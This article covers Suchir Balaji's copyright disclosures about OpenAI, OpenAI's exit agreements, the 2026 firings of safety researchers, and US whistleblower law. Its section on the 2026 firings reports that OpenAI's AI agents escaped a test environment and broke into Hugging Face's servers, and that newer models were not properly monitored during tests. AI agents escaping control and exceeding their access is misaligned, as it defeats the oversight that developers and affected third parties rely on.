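# Suchir Balaji as an OpenAI whistleblower and the debate over disclosure by AI company insiders

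## What Suchir Balaji disclosed and why he was called a whistleblower

Suchir Balaji (1998–2024) was an American AI researcher who worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, from November 2020 to August 2024. In October 2024 he said publicly that OpenAI had broken US copyright law by training its models on other people's work without permission, and he died the following month. Much of the press coverage since then has called him the OpenAI whistleblower, and people who want legal protection for AI workers have cited his case. His public statements were narrower than that label suggests, consisting of some remarks about his time at the company and a long legal argument built from public sources.

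### From training data to the New York Times

Balaji first came to OpenAI as a summer intern in 2018, according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI whistleblower found dead at home aged 26* (O'Brien, 2024). When he returned as an employee, he worked on WebGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. He then moved to organising the huge datasets of online writing and other media that OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its flagship model of 2023. His views on training data drew attention because of this later work.

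He did not see a legal problem in the work while he was doing it. "With a research project, you can, generally speaking, train on any data," he told the New York Times, in a remark that PetaPixel's *Former OpenAI Employee Condemns the Company's Data Scraping Practices* (2024) repeated. His view shifted after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and the research became a commercial product. He also told the AP that he disliked the chatbot's tendency to state falsehoods, and that the board's firing and rehiring of chief executive Sam Altman in 2023 had added to his disillusionment. He picked copyright from this "bag of issues" because it was the one it was "actually possible to do something about".

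He left OpenAI in August 2024. On 23 October the Times, which was already suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, published its interview with him, and he posted an essay on his website the same day. A few days later he told the AP that he would "try to testify" in the strongest of the copyright cases. On 18 November the Times's lawyers named him in a court filing. San Francisco police found him dead in his apartment on 26 November, and the city's medical examiner ruled the death a suicide, a finding his parents dispute.

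### His argument about fair use

Training a language model involves copying text, which can infringe copyright if done without permission unless an exception applies. AI companies rely on the fair use exception, which US courts judge by weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, the amount taken, and the effect on the market for the original. Balaji (2024) applied all four factors to ChatGPT in *When does generative AI qualify for fair use?* and concluded that none seemed to favour OpenAI.

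He began with ChatGPT's effect on the market. One study had found that traffic to Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, fell by about 12% after ChatGPT came out, though he conceded that it found no similar decline at Reddit. Shares in the homework-help company Chegg had dropped 40% after it reported that ChatGPT was hurting its growth. He also pointed to the licensing deals that OpenAI and Google had signed with publishers and websites. If a market in training licences exists, he reasoned, a company that trains without one deprives the owner of income. To assess the purpose of the use, he compared ChatGPT with a book critic. The law allows a critic to quote a book, even if the review hurts its sales, because nobody reads the review in place of the book. But a programmer who gets an answer from ChatGPT has no need to look for it on Stack Overflow. He dealt with the nature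 of the copyrighted work in a few lines, since most text online has some protection and this factor seldom decides a case.

The amount taken is where he had something of his own to offer. A model ingests whole works but rarely reproduces them, so a lawyer can say that it takes everything or almost nothing. Balaji tried to measure the share of the information in the training data that ends up in the outputs. His tool was entropy, the standard measure of how unpredictable a source of text is. Write X for the training data and Y for the model's output. The information they share is H(Y) − H(Y|X), the unpredictability of the output minus whatever unpredictability is left once the training data is fixed. Dividing by H(X) turns this into a share of the original. Nobody can compute H(Y), which would mean averaging over every possible training set, so he assumed that it is at least as large as H(X).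 That gives a floor:

share taken ≥ 1 − H(Y|X) / H(X)

The floor is higher when a trained model's answers are more predictable. He got figures between 73% and 94% for a handful of sample ChatGPT answers.

He called this analysis "pretty rough" and warned that the figures could be too high, because the training that makes ChatGPT less prone to error also makes its output more predictable and may break his assumption. His measure also doesn't distinguish an author's expression, which copyright protects, from facts, which anyone can use. A model asked for the capital of France will output "Paris" with almost no entropy, and no author owns that answer. A high score is therefore compatible with very little copying of protected expression.

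OpenAI rejected the accusation. It told the Times that it builds its models from publicly available data "in a manner protected by fair use and related principles". Meyer (2024) quoted this statement in Fortune the next day, in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, and added that plenty of copyright lawyers agreed with the company.

### Where the courts stand in late 2026

US judges have not settled whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use, and their rulings so far are mixed. In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, held that Anthropic's use of copyrighted books to train its Claude models was fair use, but he let the authors' claims over pirated copies go forward, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025) reported. Two days later Vince Chhabria, a judge in the same district, ruled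 for Meta in a similar case, largely because the authors had brought too little evidence of market harm. Both judges refused to count lost licence fees for training as harm, which weakens one part of Balaji's market argument. Chhabria gave more weight to the other part, writing that a flood of competing machine-made works could often defeat a fair use defence.

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit upheld a judgment that Ross Intelligence, a legal search startup, had infringed the copyright in Westlaw headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters sells with its case database. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes it as the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. The ruling's reach is disputed. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*,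 gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Authors Alliance, in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), thinks the panel got the law wrong. There are good reasons to be cautious about applying the ruling to ChatGPT. Before the argument, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, pointed out that Ross's tool did not generate text, that it competed directly with Westlaw, and that the headnotes were not very creative. The court called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", and its rulings don't bind judges in New York, where the Times is suing.

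Balaji considered that lawsuit the "most serious" of them. OpenAI, Microsoft and a group of five news organisations each asked Judge Sidney Stein on 4 September 2026 for summary judgment, meaning a ruling without a trial. OpenAI found 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs, while the publishers count 10.8 million articles taken, according to PPC Land, a trade news site. The United States (2026) has supported OpenAI, telling the court that a misreading of fair use would hold back scientific progress and American prosperity. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the parties were still waiting for a decision on 2 November. It is therefore still unclear whether Balaji's legal conclusion was right.

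### What was new in it

Very little of what Balaji published came from inside OpenAI. His essay contains no internal documents, no dataset names that weren't already public, and no account of a meeting or decision. He wrote that ChatGPT's training data "is not publicly known", although he had spent part of his career organising that kind of data, and said he was not claiming that OpenAI had trained on Stack Overflow or Chegg. He relied on published research, news of licensing deals, court opinions, and his own experiments, in which he retrained GPT-2, an old and freely available model, on Shakespeare and asked ChatGPT ordinary questions. An outsider with the same skills could have written the essay. He did not explain why he left out inside information. He may have been cautious about confidentiality (OpenAI's exit agreements had been a public scandal that May), or he may have thought he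 could make his argument without such information.

The interview disclosed slightly more. He confirmed that he had helped to gather and organise the data for GPT-4, and said the people around him treated the work as research, in which one may train on anything. No outsider could have given this first-hand testimony, but it added little to the record. OpenAI already said openly that it trained on material from the internet, so his description of the attitude there was about the only new information, and he gave it in general terms without naming anyone.

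### The filing that named him

The remark about attitude was relevant to whether OpenAI's infringement was wilful, which the Times's lawyers wanted to prove. A copyright owner who shows wilful infringement can win up to $150,000 in statutory damages per work, instead of the usual maximum of $30,000, so evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew and thought is valuable.

On 18 November 2024, the Times asked a magistrate judge to approve four more "custodians" at OpenAI, including Balaji, according to Legal Dive, a trade publication for company lawyers. A custodian is a person whose emails, messages and files a party to a lawsuit has to search for relevant material. The Times's lawyers argued that Balaji would have "unique and relevant documents" supporting their allegations of wilful infringement. They had earlier asked for eight other current or former employees, including the co-founder Ilya Sutskever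 and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap. Lawyers for a group of book authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, also wanted Balaji's records. Being named as a custodian did not by itself make Balaji or Lightcap a whistleblower, because lawyers choose custodians for what their files may contain, and the person need not cooperate or sympathise with the side that asks.

Later accounts often exaggerated this. Garfinkle and Schwartz (2025), in *An OpenAI whistleblower was found dead in his apartment*, wrote that the Times had "named Balaji as a witness" and that he was prepared to testify when he died. The second claim has some basis because he had told the AP that he would try to testify. But that showed only his own willingness, and O'Brien reported that no lawyer had yet questioned him under oath in a pretrial deposition. It is unknown whether the Times would have called him.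 Bradley Hulbert, an intellectual property lawyer whom Garfinkle and Schwartz interviewed, guessed that Balaji's testimony would have served mainly "for color".

### How the label spread

In October 2024, most outlets described Balaji by his former job. The Times's headline called him a "former OpenAI researcher". Meyer described him similarly in Fortune, but also referred to his "insider analysis" and expected it to play some part in the lawsuits. Hershberger (2024), in *Former OpenAI Staffer Claims AI Training Is Not Fair Use*, told the publishing trade that a former researcher had "spoken out". Gizmodo's *Former OpenAI Staffer Says the Company Is Breaking Copyright Law* called him a staffer, and PetaPixel called him an employee.

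At least one outlet called Balaji a whistleblower while he was alive. On 24 October, the day after the interview, the technology site Futurism published Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Whistleblower Disgusted That His Job Was to Vacuum Up Copyrighted Data*, whose first sentence described Balaji as "blowing the whistle" on the company's training practices. The theory that journalists invented the label after his death is therefore wrong.

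"Whistleblower" became the usual label for Balaji in December 2024. The Mercury News broke the news of his death on the 13th and described him as a former researcher known for "whistleblowing" against OpenAI. The next day, the BBC and Fortune both used "OpenAI whistleblower" in their headlines, though Fortune's article, *OpenAI whistleblower found dead in San Francisco apartment* (Ma, 2024), called him a "former OpenAI researcher" in the text. Outlets chose different headlines for the AP's story a week later. O'Brien's first line called Balaji an "engineer and whistleblower", but the AP's own headline said only that an ex-engineer who "raised legal concerns" had died, while the Guardian and the Independent both put "OpenAI whistleblower" above the same report. Legal Dive did not use the word, which may sound like a claim about legal status to its readers, who are lawyers.

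Balaji had published nothing new between October and December, so the change in wording cannot reflect new disclosures. He also does not seem to have asked to be called a whistleblower. He does not use the word in the essay or in the remarks that the AP and Fortune quoted. His mother told Garfinkle and Schwartz that when she worried about the consequences, he answered, "Mom, it's just my opinion."

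### Whether the word fits

In ordinary speech, a whistleblower is someone inside an organisation who tells outsiders about wrongdoing there, and the word usually suggests that the wrongdoing was hidden. Researchers mostly use a definition that the management scholars Janet Near and Marcia Miceli gave in 1985. By that definition, whistleblowers are current or former members of an organisation who disclose illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under their employer's control to people or bodies that may be able to act. Whistleblower protection laws define the term more narrowly.

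Balaji was plainly an insider, since Near and Miceli count former members. He also alleged wrongdoing of the right kind, a practice that OpenAI controlled and that he thought illegal. If Judge Stein rules for OpenAI this will still hold, because the definition also covers practices that are merely illegitimate, and Balaji told his mother that what the company did was unethical. (One may feel that this makes the definition too generous. It lets in anyone who leaves a company over a principle and says so.)

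Balaji took his claims to an unusual recipient, a newspaper that was already suing OpenAI. Scholars generally accept the press as a body that can bring about change, if only through publicity. Copyright owners mostly enforce their rights themselves, by going to court, so few recipients were better placed to act for someone who believed OpenAI was infringing copyright and wanted it to stop, though the lawsuit might look like a conflict of interest. The Times's lawyers asked for his files within four weeks.

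The case against the label is strong when it comes to disclosure. Garfinkle and Schwartz reported that some people object to calling Balaji a whistleblower because he didn't divulge any inside information. On this view, he was a former employee without legal training who published a legal opinion about publicly known facts. Hulbert said the essay read like the work of "a really smart non-lawyer", and a second lawyer, whom Fortune did not name, said it misunderstood the law in fundamental ways. Ed Newton-Rex is a natural comparison. He quit as head of audio at Stability AI in November 2023 because he did not believe that training on copyrighted work was fair use. Meyer described both men as employees who went public with their concerns over copyright, without calling either a whistleblower.

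The reply is that an accusation carries more weight when it comes from someone who did the work. When Balaji said that OpenAI's staff had felt free to train on anything, he was speaking as one of them, and he was offering to repeat it in court. Near and Miceli also do not require the facts to be secret. I would not rely much on the filing to support this reply, as people sometimes do, because it shows only that lawyers expected his files to hold unpublished evidence, and he never released any.

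The reply holds under the scholarly definition of a whistleblower, which Balaji loosely meets. It is weaker under the ordinary meaning, because most people who hear the word will assume that he revealed hidden facts, and he did not, apart from one general remark about attitudes at OpenAI.

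## How other OpenAI staff spoke out, from the 2024 exit agreements to the 2026 firings

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking people who left to promise never to criticise it. If they refused, they could lose shares they had already earned. Balaji still worked there. The scandal changed the terms on which he and others could leave and talk, and led several former colleagues to speak out before he did.

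### How the exit agreements worked

Equity often makes up most of a tech worker's pay, and it vests over time, meaning that the employee comes to own it. At most companies, employees who leave simply keep their vested equity. Under OpenAI's separation letter, anyone with vested units was "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them, according to a Vox passage reproduced by the blogger Hasnain. A release of claims is a promise not to sue. Companies often give severance pay in exchange for one, but OpenAI was offering people equity they already owned.

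*Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, describes a release that covered much more than lawsuits. It barred signers indefinitely from criticising OpenAI in public, doing anything that might hurt its finances or reputation, or telling anyone that the agreement existed. Signers who later broke the terms could also lose their units. Business Insider, drawing on Vox's documents, reported that some people had only seven days to sign and were warned that refusing "could impact your equity". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

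The non-disparagement clause, which bans criticism, restricts more speech than an ordinary duty of confidentiality. An engineer bound only by confidentiality can't publish an internal test result, but can still criticize OpenAI over something reported in a newspaper. A non-disparagement clause forbids that criticism too, wherever the facts came from. Balaji built his essay from public sources, so a confidentiality clause would have restricted little of it, but the non-disparagement clause in OpenAI's release would have forbidden nearly all of it.

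Because of the secrecy term in the exit agreements, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee who said nothing bad about OpenAI was content or had agreed not to criticize the company.

### What Daniel Kokotajlo gave up

The arrangement became public because Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign the agreement. He had worked on OpenAI's governance and safety teams for two years, mostly on forecasting, and announced his resignation in April 2024 on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. On 11 May he confirmed there that he had not signed, and said the equity he had forfeited was about 85% of his family's net worth. He wanted to keep his "ability to criticize the company in the future", although he was not yet sure what he would say.

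Press reports have valued the stake at between $1.7 million and nearly $2 million. The higher figure may come from confusing the stake with the family's whole net worth. If that net worth was $2 million, the stake, at 85% of it, was worth $1.7 million. About $1.7 million is probably the better figure, though it is still an estimate of what a stake in a private company was worth. The percentage is more reliable because he gave it himself.

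Kokotajlo kept the equity in the end. Vox published its first report on 17 May, and the reporter, Kelsey Piper, later said that OpenAI contacted him within three hours. The company then told former staff that it had not cancelled anyone's vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. Speaking out therefore did not cost him $1.7 million, but he believed the money was gone when he made his choice, which shows how much he wanted to be able to speak. He still wasn't entirely free to do so, because he had accepted a duty of confidentiality when he joined.

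### The apology and the complaint to the SEC

Sam Altman apologised on 18 May. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and said of the provision that allowed it, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". The blog post *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* compares his statement with Vox's later reporting. Vox had obtained company documents about the provision signed by Altman and by Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. The signatures make Altman's statement harder to accept, but they don't prove that he lied, because an executive can sign a document without reading it closely. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier, so some people at OpenAI knew about the problem before the public did. Although OpenAI had never taken anyone's equity, the threat of losing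 it could still keep people quiet.

Some former staff did not believe Altman. In April 2025, twelve of them asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and one, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew, as Fortune (2025) reported. Markov was by then working for Anthropic, a competitor, but he made the accusation under his own name in a federal court.

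OpenAI promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former staff from the ones they had signed, except where the obligation was mutual. AIWI counts five people who have said publicly that OpenAI released them, while more than 500 may have signed, according to an estimate on LessWrong. That gap is weak evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, since most people have no reason to announce their release.

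The promise also left open whether OpenAI's contracts had stopped staff from going to the authorities. In July 2024 a group of OpenAI whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that they had filed a complaint about the company's severance, non-disclosure and employee agreements. They alleged that the agreements were illegally restrictive, according to the Press Herald (2024). They argued that federal law protects people who report to regulators, and that a company may not use a contract to stop them. OpenAI spokeswoman Hannah Wong told the Washington Post that the company had "made important changes to our departure process" to remove non-disparagement terms, the Whistleblowers Blog reported. The SEC has not announced any action.

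Five senators wrote to Altman that month, noting that OpenAI required its suppliers to protect whistleblowers from reprisal and asking whether OpenAI did the same. Senator Schatz's office published the letter.

### Leike, Aschenbrenner and Brundage

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He joined Anthropic within weeks.

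OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the same team, in April. He gave his side to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June. He had written a memo calling the company's security against foreign spies inadequate and shared it with members of the board. OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was that he had sent a different document, on safety planning, to three outside researchers for comment. He said he had removed sensitive material first and that such sharing was normal at the company. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his firing.

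Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for human-level AI, announced his departure on 23 October, the day the Times published its interview with Balaji. Meyer's Fortune article covered both men, but the safety expert in its headline is Brundage. Brundage wrote on his blog that neither the leading AI companies nor the world was ready for such systems, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He wanted more freedom to publish and accused nobody of wrongdoing.

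### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven were from OpenAI, including four current employees. The other two were Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at Anthropic, and Ramana Kumar, who had left DeepMind. Seven people signed by name. The other six, who signed anonymously, were all from OpenAI and included its four current employees. Balaji, who worked at OpenAI at the time, is not among the seven named signatories, and nobody outside the group can say whether he was one of the six anonymous ones.

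The signatories argued that insiders were among the few people able to hold AI companies to account while governments did not, and that broad confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. They asked the companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will set up an anonymous process through which staff can take concerns about risks to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
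3. It will let staff raise these concerns with the public as well, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth is the most demanding for a company, but the signatories accepted that people should use an adequate anonymous process first once one exists. Until then, they argued, people should remain free to take their concerns to the public.

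OpenAI replied that "rigorous debate is crucial" and pointed to an anonymous hotline it had opened that spring. Daniel Ziegler, a signatory, told CNN that outsiders could hardly tell how seriously the company took its safety commitments. Another signatory, William Saunders, testified before the US Senate in September.

### How Balaji compares

Balaji accused OpenAI of breaking existing law, which puts him closer to the people who complained to the SEC than to Leike, Brundage or the Right to Warn signatories. Leike and Brundage mostly described dangers or poor preparation. The signatories wanted new protections because whistleblower law focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were "not yet regulated". Balaji's complaint also fits their letter rather poorly. All four of its principles concern "risk-related" criticism or information, and the signatories' examples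 run from inequality and misinformation to human extinction. Failing to pay authors could count as inequality, but only on a strained reading.

Unlike the others, Balaji also took his complaint to an organisation that was already suing OpenAI over it. Leike and Brundage addressed the public, Aschenbrenner went to the board before he went on a podcast, and the SEC complainants went to a regulator.

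Balaji revealed little confidential material, but that looks much less unusual than his critics suggest. He published no internal documents, and neither did Leike or Brundage. The Right to Warn letter contains no company secrets either. The people who gave Vox OpenAI's exit papers did reveal something hidden, and of all these disclosures, theirs most clearly changed the company's behaviour. If Balaji doesn't count as a whistleblower because he revealed so little, several of the others don't count either.

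The known consequences for Balaji were also milder than for some of the others. Aschenbrenner lost his job, and Kokotajlo was ready to lose most of his family's wealth. Balaji resigned before he spoke out, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI took anything from him afterwards. This comparison excludes his death, because including it would assume that he died over what he had said.

Balaji left OpenAI in August 2024, about three months after it promised to drop the non-disparagement clause, and this timing probably made it easier for him to speak out. If the company kept its word, he could criticize it publicly without risking his equity, which someone leaving a year earlier could not have done. This is an inference, because his exit papers don't seem to be public. He probably still owed OpenAI confidentiality, as Kokotajlo did, which would fit with the lack of inside information in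 his essay.

### The firings of 2026

Two years later, the debate shifted from what former staff could say to whom current staff could talk to. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety employees: Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact during the investigation; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on it; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager.

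OpenAI said at the time that the fired safety team members had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). On 9 October it described a "breach of trust" and denied that the firings were about "safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It has not publicly given a specific example.

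Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees that they published on 8 October. They denied leaking to The Information, a technology news site that had reported on a hard-to-monitor model design. They wrote that Korbak had tried to follow policies that the company was still writing during the investigation. They said Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models monitorable, with senior staff's knowledge, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Wang, by their account, had access to an executive's email for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove that access, and had reported herself within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message.

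OpenAI and the fired employees disagree even about what reasons the company gave them. Korbak wrote on X that the only reason he heard, and only verbally, was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI told Forlini of a pattern of violations without linking the firings to METR. However, according to NPR's paraphrase in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said the mishandling "went beyond" work with an outside evaluator, which suggests that this work was part of it.

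According to details that emerged later in October, OpenAI reportedly checked the three researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). Using disappearing messages looks bad, but many people do so out of habit, and the setting does not show what the messages contained. The researchers maintain that they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. Balesni did share edited materials, so part of the dispute may be over who decides what is sensitive. Aschenbrenner and OpenAI had much the same dispute in 2024.

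Politicians quickly called the three fired employees whistleblowers, a word the employees did not use in their letter. They published their complaint only after losing their jobs and had not set out to expose OpenAI to the public, whereas Balaji left the company before accusing it. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) wrote that the law was unlikely to protect the three as whistleblowers.

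On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the firing of "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason to fire them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and asked for a promise that it would not fire people for sharing safety information. Before the firings, Republican state attorneys general had demanded that OpenAI not punish anyone for "protected whistleblowing activity", according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*.

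In Casar's letter, the lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI had left this out of its August reply to Casar. The new letter contained eleven sets of questions to be answered by 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published an answer.

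## Whether whistleblower law covers a disclosure like his

The United States has no general law protecting whistleblowers in private companies. Instead, various federal and state statutes protect certain workers who report certain things to certain people. Several of these statutes cover claims like Balaji's, that a company broke federal law. But he made his claim to a newspaper and on his own website, and the statutes most relevant to AI workers do not protect disclosures made in those ways.

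### How a disclosure qualifies

Whether a statute protects a disclosure usually depends on who made it, what it was about, who received it, whether the person had good grounds for believing it, and whether the employer retaliated. A worker normally has to meet all five conditions. Someone who reports a real crime can lose because the report went to the wrong recipient. If the employer never retaliated, the worker has nothing to sue over, even if the other four conditions are met.

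A worker does not have to be right to meet the requirement about belief. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide published by AIWI, calls a belief reasonable if a reasonable person with similar expertise would have held it in the same circumstances. Employees rarely have all the evidence. If the law protected only correct reports, a careful person would wait for a court to rule before saying anything, which would defeat the law's purpose.

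Balaji would therefore not lose protection just because OpenAI won on fair use. Federal judges have since disagreed about how fair use applies to AI training, so it would be hard to argue that no reasonable engineer could have thought OpenAI was infringing. OpenAI could point to his lack of legal training, but the test compares him with people of similar expertise.

### Section 1102.5, the California law of 2024

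Most of the leading US AI companies are headquartered in California, and *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the legal research group LawAI, describes *Section 1102.5* (2024) of the California Labor Code as the most important existing protection for their staff. The section forbids employers to retaliate against employees for disclosing what they have "reasonable cause to believe" is a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a regulation. Copyright law is a federal statute, so the section covers the subject of Balaji's disclosure, and he did not need to show that anyone was in danger.

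Balaji took his concerns to The New York Times, but the section protects only reports to public authorities, to the employee's superiors, and to colleagues who have the power to investigate or correct the violation. It does not cover disclosures to a newspaper or to the general public.

He may also not have counted as an "employee" under the section, since he had left OpenAI two months before the interview. One subdivision bars employers from punishing a worker for a report made in an earlier job, but the section has no explicit rule for people who first speak out after leaving.

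The section would have protected Balaji if he had told a manager at OpenAI that the training data broke copyright law. It is unclear whether he did, and his essay does not mention it. The section also covers people who testify before a "public body conducting an investigation, hearing, or inquiry". A court might count as such a body, in which case the section could have protected testimony in the Times's lawsuit even though it did not protect the interview.

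There is no public evidence of retaliation either. If OpenAI had punished him for a protected report, he would have had to show that the report was a "contributing factor" in the punishment. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a law firm's guide for employers, explains that the California Supreme Court confirmed this standard in 2022 in Lawson v. PPG. A 2023 state law, SB 497, made retaliation easier to show by creating a presumption of it when an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of the report. The section also provides for a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, paid to the employee.

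### What SB 53 added

California passed *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) eleven months after the interview. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including OpenAI. The law gives extra protection to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", such as an AI system causing injury after its developer loses control of it. These employees may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no law, and they may also report violations of the law's transparency rules.

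The threshold for catastrophic risk is high. The company's activities must create a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also happen in one of three ways:

- a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a model carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
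- a model escapes the control of its developer or user.

Balaji's claim falls well short of SB 53's threshold because authors' losses, even if they exceeded $1 billion, would not arise from a single incident of the kind the law covers. His work on training data would probably not have made him a covered employee either. Like Section 1102.5, SB 53 does not protect disclosures to the press. It protects disclosures to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to address the problem.

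Critics think SB 53 is too narrow even for the safety staff it was meant to help. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says "covered employee" could mean anyone with some responsibility for information security, or only a few people on a safety team, and that a court may have to decide which. The term excludes contractors, although AI companies often use them to test models. A risk of 49 deaths would be too small to qualify, whereas New York's law covers serious harm to one person. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* also calls the definition of covered employee narrow and "unprecedented". *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility, and an early draft of the bill did cover contractors and unpaid advisers.

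The narrow definition has some merit, since safety staff are probably the best judges of catastrophic risk. SB 53 also requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. Anyone who uses it gets monthly updates, and the company's officers and directors see the reports every quarter. But the $10,000 penalty for retaliation is negligible for a company that size, and a lawsuit by the employee is a more serious threat.

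SB 53 also helps employees who do not count as covered. It requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks and forbids them to make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Any employee who reasonably believes that the company has broken these rules can report it under Section 1102.5. California law therefore now prohibits some dangerous conduct that was legal when Balaji left OpenAI.

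### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill before the U.S. Senate, would have suited Balaji better in most respects. It covers former employees and contractors as well as current staff. Its definition of an "AI violation" has two parts. The first is any violation of federal law "related to or committed during" the development, deployment or use of AI, which would include infringing copyright to train a model. The second is a failure to respond appropriately when AI may pose a "substantial and specific danger" to national security or to the public's health or safety. The bill also protects reports of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, so it would have suited Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board.

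In *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, Luskin writes that workers would need only to act in good faith. The bill is a little stricter because it requires a reasonable belief, but she is right that workers would not have to prove a violation.

A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not decided within 180 days, the worker could sue in federal court and ask for a jury trial. Remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation for losses and legal fees. No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not force the worker into private arbitration first. For someone who had already resigned, as Balaji had, reinstatement and back pay would be less useful than the ban on retaliation after employment, which covers blacklisting and threats.

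But the bill would not have protected his interview or his essay. It protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, the attorney general, members and committees of Congress, and people inside the company with authority to act. It probably would not protect testimony in the Times's lawsuit either, since it covers court actions by government agencies and the lawsuit is private.

Courts have already read a very similar list strictly. In 2007 Boeing fired two auditors, Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann, who had complained to managers about the company's auditing and then given information to a Seattle newspaper. They sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law that protects people who report fraud at publicly traded companies. The act covers people who "cause information to be provided" to Congress or a regulator, and the auditors argued that a news story may eventually do that. In *Tides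 v. The Boeing Co* (2011), Judge Silverman rejected this argument for a unanimous panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. He reasoned that if telling a reporter counted, telling almost anyone would count, and the list of recipients would have no purpose. The AI bill does not contain the phrase the auditors relied on, so an AI worker who went to the press would have a weaker argument. The auditors' earlier complaints to managers did not protect their disclosure to the newspaper, and an internal complaint by Balaji would not have protected his interview.

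The results for what Balaji did in October 2024, assuming that each law had been in force at the time, are as follows.

| | Section 1102.5 | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speaker:** former employee who had worked on training data | Unclear | Probably not | Yes |
| **Subject:** copyright infringement | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Recipient:** newspaper and website | No | No | No |
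| **Reasonable belief** | Probably | Not relevant, as the subject does not fit | Probably |
| **Retaliation** | None known | None known | None known |

### What would have changed the answer

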